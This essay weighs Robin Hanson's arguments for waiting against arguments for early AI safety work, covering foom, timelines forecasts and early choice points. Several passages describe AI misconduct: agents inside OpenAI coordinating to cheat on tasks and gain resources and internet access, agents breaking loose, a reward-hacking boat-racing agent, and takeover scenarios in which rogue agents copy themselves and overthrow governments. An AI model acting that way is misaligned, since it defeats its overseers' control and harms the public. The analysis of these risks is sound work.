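If all four are true, people who wait for the problem to appear will be too late to fix it. They also can't plan to start work shortly before it appears, because they don't know when that will be.

### How foom would work

Hanson, who thinks foom unlikely, defined it in a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It starts with an AI system and a small team, both tiny by global standards. The team greatly improves the system by finding a major innovation in its architecture. The team and its improved AI then quickly find several related innovations, while other teams improve much less. Soon the system is better than the rest of the world put together at one key task, such as stealing resources or making itself smarter. It uses that advantage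 to gain resources until it is more powerful than everyone else combined. The whole process takes between a few hours and a few months. Hanson also allowed for a version without a major innovation, in which the system's abilities grow disproportionately once it passes a certain size.

Someone can believe that machines will soon be far smarter than people, and that a world full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours, without believing in foom. Foom also requires one small team to leave all the others behind. In a March 2023 post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson predicted that the world economy would one day go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it might double every few months or faster. But if many firms and countries grow together, none of them can easily overpower the rest.

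Hanson conceded that if such a local explosion might happen soon, it could make sense for everyone, not just the system's builders, to worry now about controlling it. Law, competition and politics keep today's powerful organisations in check, but they might not restrain a system stronger than the rest of the world. Safety would then depend more on the system's initial design.

Yudkowsky's side of the argument starts with the claim that nothing stops AI at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that once people automate a task, computers usually come to do it far better, faster and on a larger scale than any person. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed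 human players in three days. The essay therefore predicts that AI with human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence.

Go is good evidence that AI can pass quickly through the range of human ability, but weaker evidence that one team will get far ahead of the others. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and get a clear result from each one, while most research gives slower and noisier feedback. Winning at Go also doesn't give a program resources it could use to hold back its rivals.

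In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes suggests another way a jump could happen. People have built many things that amplify their thinking, including software, books, computers and ways of cooperating. If one version of an AI could make little use of them and the next could use them fully, a small improvement in the AI would bring a large increase in its power, perhaps within weeks or months. Byrnes wasn't very confident of this, but he noted that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for expecting gradual change, gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance.

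Hanson's own account of human evolution fits this idea rather well. He told AI Impacts that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains. Modest improvements in watching, copying and communicating took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could build up knowledge from one generation to the next. Hanson uses this as evidence that there are no great innovations in intelligence left to discover. It is decent evidence for his claim, but it also suggests that modest changes in design can lead to an enormous difference in power.

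### How likely foom has to be

Even if a sudden jump is possible, early work is worth doing only if it improves the system's design. A jump that came from an innovation nobody had foreseen would make waiting dangerous, but it would also make early work less effective, because researchers would be trying to make a design safe without knowing what it was. Szilard was in this position in 1934, when he took precautions over a chain reaction that didn't work.

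When Hanson discussed these questions online with Wei Dai in 2019, another reader suggested that if progress is gradual, people will see the danger coming and provide far more money later. The reader therefore thought that if a sudden jump ("foom") has a 50% chance of happening, anyone spending money today should spend it on preparing for that case.

We can work out how likely foom has to be for this to hold. Let p be the chance of foom. Suppose that work done now helps only if foom happens, and that saved money helps only if it doesn't, but quadruples before anyone spends it. Suppose also that the gradual case will eventually receive 100 times as much work, so that by Cotton-Barratt's rule each extra unit there is worth a hundredth as much. Early work is then better if

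p > (4/100) × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 4 percent. If researchers' ignorance of the design makes early work only a tenth as effective, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. Someone who agrees with Hanson that foom is unlikely, but not impossible, might therefore still favour some early work. It depends on how much researchers can do before they know the design.

### One big step or many small ones

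Hanson doubts foom mainly because he thinks progress isn't very lumpy, meaning that it comes mostly in many small steps rather than a few large jumps. Lumpiness matters because two people can agree on the average date for human-level AI and still disagree about whether it could arrive soon.

In Hanson's example, the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, the chance that it comes next year is 1 in 200. Hanson agreed that half a percent is "pretty high" and that people facing such odds had better do something. But if human-level AI takes many small steps, quick progress on some steps largely offsets delays on others. It might then arrive 10 percent earlier or later than expected, but almost certainly not next year.

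The table extends his example to different numbers of breakthroughs. The breakthroughs have to happen one after another, each after its own random wait, and the total wait always averages 200 years.

| Breakthroughs needed | Standard deviation of the arrival date | Chance of arrival within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.08% |
| 100 | 20 years | Practically zero |

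Requiring four breakthroughs instead of one makes an early surprise more than a hundred times less likely. So Hanson only needs to show that progress doesn't depend on one or two remaining ideas, not that it's perfectly smooth.

Hanson's most concrete evidence comes from citations. The most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, but they should receive most of them if a few ideas were responsible for most progress. He says the pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics. Engineering seems similar. He recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the improvement. Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which makes progress smoother still.

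Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, was a lump. But he thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing, and he remembered an analysis in which it was on trend after adjusting for the computing power its makers had used. He said he would change his mind if there were evidence that a better architecture can make a system vastly better. A 10 percent improvement would hardly affect when AI arrives, but a 100-fold improvement could suddenly put one team far ahead. Researchers could measure how much architecture matters by building systems with different architectures and varying the effort they put into each.

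Byrnes doubts that citations can settle the matter. Mathematicians failed to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of space, for about a century, until Grigori Perelman, working alone, announced a proof in 2002. He had built on ideas from the 1980s, so the progress looks gradual in hindsight, but until the proof appeared nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. The Wright brothers flew before most people thought flight was close, and many refused to believe it even after public demonstrations. Citations are as widely spread in mathematics and engineering as elsewhere, so a wide spread is compatible with occasional sudden advances. Byrnes thinks it shows only that many people work on different problems.

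He is right about citations, but his examples support only part of the argument for foom. Perelman and the Wrights show that outsiders, and even experts, can fail to see an achievement coming, but not that the achievement gives its makers power over everyone else. The first aeroplane could barely fly, and rivals had years to catch up before aircraft mattered much in war. An unexpected arrival leaves people unprepared, though they can still respond if the first system is weak.

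Hanson's calculation also has a gap unrelated to lumpiness. It assumes that people know roughly how far away AI is, and without that knowledge, even smooth progress doesn't rule out an early arrival. Suppose progress is perfectly smooth, and there is a 90 percent chance that human-level AI is 200 years away and a 10 percent chance that it is 15 years away. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is 10 percent, slightly higher than if everything depended on one breakthrough.

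Hanson thought he was sure enough about the timing, because he had asked people with long experience in parts of AI how far their own specialty had come in 20 years. If a typical answer is a tenth of the way to human level, getting all the way there would take 200 years at that rate. He trusted this method more than asking directly for dates, because people overlook obstacles when they think about a problem in the abstract. But he added that past experience is relevant only if the field keeps similar tools, people and incentives. Byrnes thought that nobody knew when AGI would come, and that nobody could justify ruling it out within 20 years.

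### Only one try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument that doesn't depend on a very fast jump. They argue that people can survive and learn from their mistakes until an AI could overpower humanity, but may not survive the first serious mistake after that. Engineers therefore have to develop their safety methods on systems that can't win a conflict with humanity, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that can. Space probes pose a similar problem, because engineers can test them as much as they like on the ground but can't retrieve them after launch.

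This point comes eventually even if AI improves slowly. But slow improvement makes the last safe system more like the first dangerous one, so more of what people learned from the earlier system should still apply. The argument is strong only if methods that work on the weaker system are likely to fail on the slightly stronger one. One reason to expect this is that an AI that would lose a conflict has nothing to gain by starting one, so it may behave well whatever its goals are. Its situation changes once it could win, and no safe test can fully reproduce the new situation.

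A comment under Hanson's 2017 post gives an optimistic reply. AI systems will start weak and gain ability gradually, and if they can keep the peace among themselves, people can use the friendlier ones to help control the others. People would then have many tries, because no single system could defeat all the rest. But this protection fails if the systems act together, and recent experience is discouraging. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book came out, describe swarms of agents inside OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. (So8res is Soares's username.)

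Other critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, object to treating AI as a separate species that rivals humanity. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors. If they are right, there is no single moment when control passes to an AI, so people don't have only one try to get it right. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents doesn't refute this view, since people eventually regained control, but it does make AI look less like electricity.

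The physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that stories of AI takeover skip the practical difficulties. Even a brilliant machine would need years to move the materials for its own factories, and it would have to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. This is a good objection to predictions of extinction within a few years, but a weaker one to predictions that humans will lose control, because an AI might make itself impossible to remove from computer networks and governments long before it could replace human industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover and from the time when everyone is dead. Early work has to be finished before the point of no return, which may be the hardest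 of the three to notice.

The one-try argument sets a deadline for safety work but not a starting date. Hanson could accept the deadline and reply that the work is most useful in the last years before it, when the systems people can study most resemble the dangerous one. To justify an early start, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that the work takes longer than those last years allow.

### Hanson's forecast and Christiano's

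In 2019 Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and he told Wei Dai that AGI wasn't remotely close. Dai quoted Christiano's 2018 forecast of a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35 percent chance within 20. Hanson called these predictions crazily extreme and said he would happily bet against them. The forecast periods end in 2028 and 2038, so any such bet would still be open.

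We would learn more about whose forecast was better if human labour became obsolete by 2038 than if it didn't. Suppose Hanson had given this a 1 percent chance, against Christiano's 35 percent. If it happens, Christiano will have assigned the result 35 times as much probability as Hanson did. If it doesn't, Hanson will have assigned only about one and a half times as much as Christiano, who also thought this outcome more likely than not.

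Events since 2019 fit Christiano's view better. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result covered in Wiblin's reading list on this year's change in forecasts. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes the crisis this caused among mathematicians, some of whom now wonder what their work is for. In software, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AIs have completed tasks that would take people months or years. For example, Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, almost entirely by itself.

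The answers to these tasks are fairly easy to check, but Hanson always said that intelligence consists mostly of handling many small, messy problems. He told AI Impacts that nobody could yet build an artificial cockroach that survived among real predators and parasites. Some of that gap remains. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by next year. But an AI doesn't need a cockroach's skills to do AI research, so even if it learns the messy tasks last, people may get no extra time to prepare.

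### Steady progress, uncertain dates

Hanson's view that progress would be mostly visible and gradual has held up much better than his estimate of how far there was to go. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast describes AI as getting a bit more useful every month for years, "gradually but relentlessly", while the public mood swung. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a human needs for it, before AI's success rate falls to 50%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps in 2025, even though companies had trained much bigger models. Redwood Research reports one big jump at the start of 2026, but the measurement behind it is unreliable.

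Smooth progress can be slow, as with Hanson's locomotives, which improved over two centuries, or much faster. An AI system that can do one-hour tasks needs about 11 doublings in task length to do tasks that take a person a full working year. That takes a little over six years at 210 days per doubling, and about four years at 135 days.

People who extended such trends have forecast well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's early forecast, mostly came true, although his political and cultural ones mostly didn't. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and expert forecasters known for their record on world events underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by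 less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. Eighteen months is a short test, and a few more years could favour a different group.

Turning these trends into a date has been much harder. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helped to found, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed, but they changed sharply less than three months later.

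METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

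Others expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work is 2040, and he gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. Patel, who hosted their debate, reports that neither thought this difference was huge and that both wanted a serious plan either way. Toby Ord told Wiblin in July that AI improving itself probably won't set off an explosion, but that the possibility was credible enough to prepare for now.

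Yudkowsky's premise that nobody can foresee the date is therefore partly right. People have foreseen the general direction years ahead, but a single report can still shift careful forecasters' estimates by a year or more. Particular dangerous abilities are even harder to foresee. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking skills comparable to a nation state's in its Mythos model. After US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking codes, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* on 3 December that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had considered in advance.

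Progress that is visible inside a company may also be hidden from everyone else. In Yudkowsky and colleagues' chronology, agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and only in August did people learn that events had been much worse than the company had implied. Hanson's gradual warnings would still have come in this case, but they would have reached outsiders about three months late. That delay matters a great deal if an intelligence explosion takes less than a year, though it matters little if AI is decades away.

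### Could one company now pull away?

If an explosion happens soon, it will probably start inside a large AI company rather than with the small, obscure team in Hanson's definition. Rivals and governments already watch these companies closely, which makes a complete surprise less likely. But faster research could still turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and its AI makes research ten times as fast. Those three months would then give it as much extra progress as two and a half years at the historical pace.

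The economist Charles Jones gives a reason to doubt that research will speed up so much. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain whose strength depends on its weakest link. Tasks that AI can't do limit total output, however fast the others become. If AI could instantly do the work that used to take four-fifths of a research project's time, and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only five times faster. Jones thinks that AI could raise the growth of American income per person from its long-run 2 percent a year to more than 5 percent, but only after decades, when AI has automated almost all the weak links. Anthropic approached him about a job after he had finished the paper, and he has worked there since the end of June.

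Jones's argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion in the whole economy. It applies less well to foom, which requires superiority in only one key task. If that task is AI research, the important weak links are those inside a laboratory, such as the wait for experiments to finish. If the task is theft, there may be fewer weak links. Slow growth in ordinary businesses over the next two years would therefore be weak evidence about whether one company's AI was gaining a large lead.

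In 2019 Christiano expected AI to progress gradually, but he now describes something close to foom. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises an interview in which Christiano said that rogue agents might take control of their own company, spread billions of copies of themselves across the internet, and then overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was very uncertain, but thought this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months. He also worried that AI companies' poor security would let foreign governments steal their models. Theft would narrow the leader's advantage and so make a local explosion less likely, but it would also make AI harder to stop.

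### Hanson's conditions for starting

Hanson's rule was to start building a research field when the time left roughly matches the time the field needs to grow, which was about ten years for AI governance. Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters, has a median forecast of 14 years until full automation. Under Hanson's rule, anyone who accepts even that forecast should support building the field now, whether or not they expect a sudden jump in AI.

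Hanson also said he would be very surprised to meet a broadly experienced AI researcher who thought the field was almost there. Christiano's warning comes close to that, and Wiblin's reading list includes a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to manage the speed of AI development. Hanson might reply, as he did to Wei Dai, that people in every research area ask for more money and the rest of us can't make a habit of believing them. That rule is reasonable for judging requests for money, but it is less useful for judging employees' requests for the means to slow their own industry, or proofs and programs that outsiders can check.

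Hanson's own forecast seems to have changed little. In a short, undated contribution to *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he wrote that AGI "probably won't be here until 2150". He recalled that impressive demonstrations in 1983 had persuaded him to leave graduate school for nine years of AI research, and that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. In the March 2023 post, he expected the great economic transition sometime in the next few centuries. He based both forecasts on the record of earlier booms, and neither deals with AI that speeds up AI research.

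Anyone who still holds Hanson's forecast can consistently keep waiting, but that forecast is now unusual even among sceptics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams sets out the limits of responsible scepticism about AI, separating claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. People can doubt that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years and still accept that AI will do more and more of the work of building AI. Under Hanson's rule, whether the date is 2027 or 2040 affects which projects can finish in time, but in either case it is no longer too early to start.

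## Arguments for early work on AI if progress is gradual

In August 2017 Hanson wrote that foom still seemed to be the main reason for society to worry about AI so far in advance. Wei Dai drafted a reply that month and posted it in 2019, listing four other reasons. All four allow for gradual progress, meaning that many companies and countries advance together, even if quickly, and no single team overpowers the rest.

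High stakes alone don't justify early work on AI, just as they wouldn't have justified work on nuclear war in the year 1000. Each of these reasons therefore has to show early leverage or an early choice point.

### Wei Dai's four reasons

Dai doubted that property rights would survive once AIs were far more capable than human property owners. If they don't, humans can't count on living off their investments while machines run the economy, and a worldwide explosion in AI may be about as dangerous as a local one. This is a reason to worry about a worldwide explosion, but it doesn't show that anyone has to act early. It would point to an early choice point only if protecting human property depended on laws or AI designs that people had to establish while they still had more power than AIs.

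Another of Dai's reasons was that aligned systems might never catch up with unaligned ones. Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them from drifting, is an extra constraint on its design, which Dai expected to be very costly both in building the system and in running it. If the first human-level AIs lack such values, aligned AIs will arrive later and cost more. Suppose aligned and unaligned AIs start out managing equal wealth. If the unaligned AIs' wealth doubles ten times while the aligned AIs' wealth doubles nine times, the aligned AIs end up with a third of the total. Ten doublings take about 150 years at today's growth rate, which leaves plenty of time to close the gap, but only five years if wealth doubles every six months.

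This argument describes an early choice point, which ends when companies widely deploy the first human-level systems. One reader objected that an uncontrollable AI is no use to anyone, so developers will build in controls in their own interest. The reader added that full alignment is a different and probably much harder problem. So companies will probably fix the faults their customers notice, while early research would have to deal with the rest, or make alignment cheap enough that nobody has a reason to skip it.

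Dai also thought that control of the economy might pass to AIs slowly by their standards but quickly by ours. Suppose AIs control 1 percent of all wealth, and their holdings double every year relative to everyone else's. They will control 56 percent after seven years and 91 percent after ten. People would see this coming, but they might not have long to respond. Whether this scenario shows early leverage depends on how long the necessary safety work takes. Seven years' warning is ample if Hanson is right that money and people can mostly substitute for time, but too short if some of the work takes ten years whatever the budget.

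Dai's last reason for early work was the risk of AI persuasion. Superintelligent AI may follow soon after human-level AI, and it might produce propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments that change what people believe and value. Someone without an equally capable, aligned AI to protect her might keep her property but lose control of her beliefs and values. Unlike most dangers, this one would damage the judgement people need to recognise and respond to it, so waiting for it to appear might not work. If AI can persuade people this effectively, decisions that need independent judgement face an early choice point.

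The evidence for that is mixed. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. AI can evidently change firmly held beliefs, though here it moved them towards the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people may react to persuasive AI by becoming more stubborn and ignoring good arguments along with bad ones.

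In the discussion that followed, Dai gave another reason to start early that doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. The safest approaches to alignment seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century to find, so starting only after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, but Dai replied that it could complement work on actual systems. This is an argument for early leverage only if solving the problems is both necessary and possible. Philosophers have disagreed about what is valuable for more than two thousand years, so another century may not be enough. Dai sensibly concluded that people should also investigate whether other approaches could be just as safe without the philosophy.

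### Research that takes longer than AGI

Steven Byrnes gave two more reasons in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*. The simpler one is that safety research may take longer than building AGI. If AGI takes 20 years, the safety research takes 25, and both start today, the safety research finishes five years late. Waiting ten years for a warning before starting it would make it fifteen years late.

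Byrnes imagines AI improving over a decade or two, with worse accidents each year. Researchers propose many fixes, but some don't work and others make the AI less useful, so people keep experimenting with the more powerful designs. Some countries try to regulate the research. Others tell themselves that a more capable AI would understand people better, and might even hunt down last year's runaway systems, which are still copying themselves across the internet.

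In this scenario, people get all the warnings Hanson expects, but the warnings don't help enough. Car crashes lead to safer roads because engineers can usually work out what went wrong and fix it. Byrnes points out that someone could observe an AGI misbehaving and reproduce the fault without knowing how to fix it. Whether this shows early leverage depends on the dispute over serial time, since a fault that a thousand researchers can fix in a year doesn't need one researcher working for decades.

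Byrnes also disputes the idea that nobody can do much yet. He says he could list dozens of open problems on which researchers are already making progress. Some depend on the design, such as how to make AGI safe if people build it with methods like today's, or with algorithms like those of the human brain. Others concern what people should want from AGI. Preparing for several designs reduces the damage from nearsightedness, but if four designs are equally likely, a project that suits only one of them has a three in four chance of being wasted.

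### Choosing a line of research

Byrnes's other reason for early work is that AI research has an early choice point. The research people do today determines what kind of AGI they will build, and some kinds will be harder to make safe or to keep under international control. He wrote in 2019 that important decisions were "swooshing by us as we speak". If a dangerous line of research is still decades from success and there is a solid argument against it, the world can probably agree to pursue another one. But it will be very hard to persuade everyone not to run working AGI code once someone has posted it online.

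This case does well on three of the four tests for a choice point. The chance to choose can pass before any harm is visible. The effects of the choice can persist, since money, skills and equipment collect around a successful design, as they did around light-water reactors. And in 2019 a fairly small number of funders and laboratories could have influenced the direction of research. But they probably could not have known which direction was safer. Byrnes's own list of unsolved questions included whether to build agents with explicit goals, assistants, or systems that only answer questions.

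Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critics of his general outlook, give part of an answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that some designs are more likely than others to go wrong, and single out systems that learn by trial and error to maximise one score over a long period. One such program, playing a boat-racing game, learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect such agents to be more useless than dangerous in the real world, but still call research into alternatives important.

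The case for research is fairly good when people with such different expectations favour it. In 2019 the argument supported comparing designs more than abandoning any of them. Companies have since spent so much on large language models that the easiest time to base AI on a different design has probably passed. Smaller choices remain open, such as whether models keep reasoning in words that people can read.

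### What people can leave to better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence want to prepare only by working on alignment. They argue that a misaligned AI will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve everyone's other problems. This is Hanson's advice with future AI in place of savings, and MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper partly to explain when this argument fails.

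They agree with the argument for waiting in many cases. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drugs by hand today will make a difference only in the few years before that happens. They estimate that total AI research effort will grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human research effort, if current trends continue that far. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. So for any task that AI will be able to do, waiting could yield far more than the fourfold gain Hanson expected from thirty years of investment.

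But they also expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. This doesn't require foom, because many companies and countries could take part. They illustrate this pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Waiting is safe only if institutions have time to learn by trial and error, and at this pace they would have little.

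MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people shouldn't leave a challenge to later AI if the challenge will arrive before AI that can handle it. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company. The group would then control superintelligence, so others couldn't use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, since it would be easier for an AI to take power with the help of willing people who already have some. AI that damages public debate could likewise arrive before AI that helps people govern it.

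People also shouldn't wait if the challenge will come late but the opportunity to deal with it closes early. This can happen in three ways.

Early rules can set lasting precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important agreement has stayed practically unchanged for nearly 60 years.

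*Time lags.* Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. People also need years to learn a subject. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken the job well before then.

*The veil of ignorance.* People agree more easily on fair rules while they don't know who will benefit from breaking them. Almost everyone in the United States might now accept that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear which people could gain that power from AI, those people will have a reason to resist rules against it.

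### A sure 20 percent

The last of these is easiest to see between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty if it wins the race to superintelligence. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything.

Suppose a country's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so that each extra bit matters less than the one before. A sure 20 percent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2. The country would accept any sure share above 4 percent, since √0.04 is also 0.2. Its rival, with an 80 percent chance of winning, would accept any sure share above 64 percent, and so would give up as much as 36 percent to avoid the gamble. Any deal that gives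 the weaker country between 4 and 36 percent leaves both better off than the gamble would.

The table shows what happens to this range as the likely winner becomes clearer.

| Weaker country's chance of winning | Smallest sure share it would accept | Largest share its rival would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

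The opportunity shrinks well before the race ends, so negotiators who wait for an obvious leader will have little left to bargain over. This makes it a good example of an early choice point. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem here than in most cases, because the two governments don't need to know how superintelligence works to see that sharing is safer than risking total defeat.

The calculation assumes that both sides value security. A government that cares mainly about coming first may prefer the gamble. The winner also has to keep its promise when nobody can force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI might eventually make binding treaties possible, for instance through verifiable limits built into automated armies. If that technology arrives only after one side has won, it will be too late to secure the winner's promise, and until then the two countries would have to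 rely on ordinary treaties and inspections.

### Improving the help, and what to defer

Early work can also affect what help people get from AI and when they get it. In 2025, officials in sensitive parts of the American and British governments couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that removing such obstacles and collecting the data needed to train useful systems could make AI's help available a few months sooner, which would matter a great deal if a decade's progress happens in a year. They also want developers to decide in advance how AI should behave in unusual situations, such as when a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional.

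Some people will lose the influence they have now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers will lose most of this power once AI can do their jobs, so this is a clear case of early leverage. The 2026 statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies is a mild version of the proposal.

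They would defer most work on nanotechnology and on techniques for reshaping human preferences, because both will probably come late in the explosion. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these areas, much as Hanson wants a few people to keep watch on AI. They also suggest an agreement that nobody send probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that people can later use superintelligence to think about how to govern the settlement of other star systems.

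The test identifies problems that can't wait, but we may not yet have good answers to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the rights of digital beings among these problems, but admit that society could make grave mistakes in many directions. If each copy of an AI had a vote, for example, power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. A law passed now might set a lasting precedent, which is a reason to act early only if the precedent is good. For problems like this, study and temporary rules seem wiser than a permanent settlement.

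### How society already controls powerful organisations

Hanson thinks existing institutions can do most of what is needed to control AI. In his 2017 post, he observed that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than individuals, yet they remain largely under control, and none has destroyed the world. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving every action in advance or studying an organisation's motives in detail. People can take a harmful firm to court or stop buying from it, and politicians can leave it out of their coalitions. Small organisations survive beside much larger ones, and ordinary people hold shares and votes in organisations they could never understand in full.

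These methods sometimes fail, and Hanson gave wars, revolutions, theft and lies as examples. But whoever builds an AI system already has good reasons to control it, since a failure would lose them their investment and might bring lawsuits or retaliation. He saw no need for everyone else to worry about these systems decades before they exist.

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) develops the argument. If AI progresses like earlier broad technologies, many competing suppliers will offer similar systems that improve gradually. AIs will then help and harm people mainly through familiar relationships, such as those between employer and employee or between armies. Competition limits the harm in these relationships today, because employees can leave bad employers and armies restrain each other. People will also have their own AI advisers.

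Hanson sees no reason to fear losing control to an AI more than losing it to a group of people. An AI that ran a firm or an army might stop obeying its owners, but human managers and generals sometimes do too, and societies have long experience of coups. Most of the loss would fall on the owner. Where bystanders are at risk, as with cars, planes and nuclear plants, Hanson would require the operator to carry enough liability insurance to cover the damage.

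This is a serious case for waiting, because the institutions exist, have worked on many kinds of organisations, and don't depend on any theory of AI. Insurance is the weakest part of the case. An insurer can pay for a crashed car or plane, but it can't compensate the victims of a disaster that exceeds its assets or destroys the courts. Competition between armies stops any one of them from dominating the others, but it protects civilians only if at least one army needs them or cares about them.

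### Are smarter agents harder to control?

In 2019 Hanson turned to a more gradual story of failure, which Paul Christiano had published that year. Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals people can measure than goals they actually care about. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police might reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Some AI systems might also seek influence for its own sake. Human control would weaken gradually, possibly without a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Eventually, many automated systems might fail together, and people might be unable to recover.

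Hanson read this as a claim about agency, which in economics means a relationship where one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for her. An agent who knows things the principal can't see may earn more than the job requires (an agency rent), and the principal may get less of what she wanted (agency failure). In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that these losses should grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AIs do twice as much for people, people might lose twice as much to imperfect agents, but they would still gain overall.

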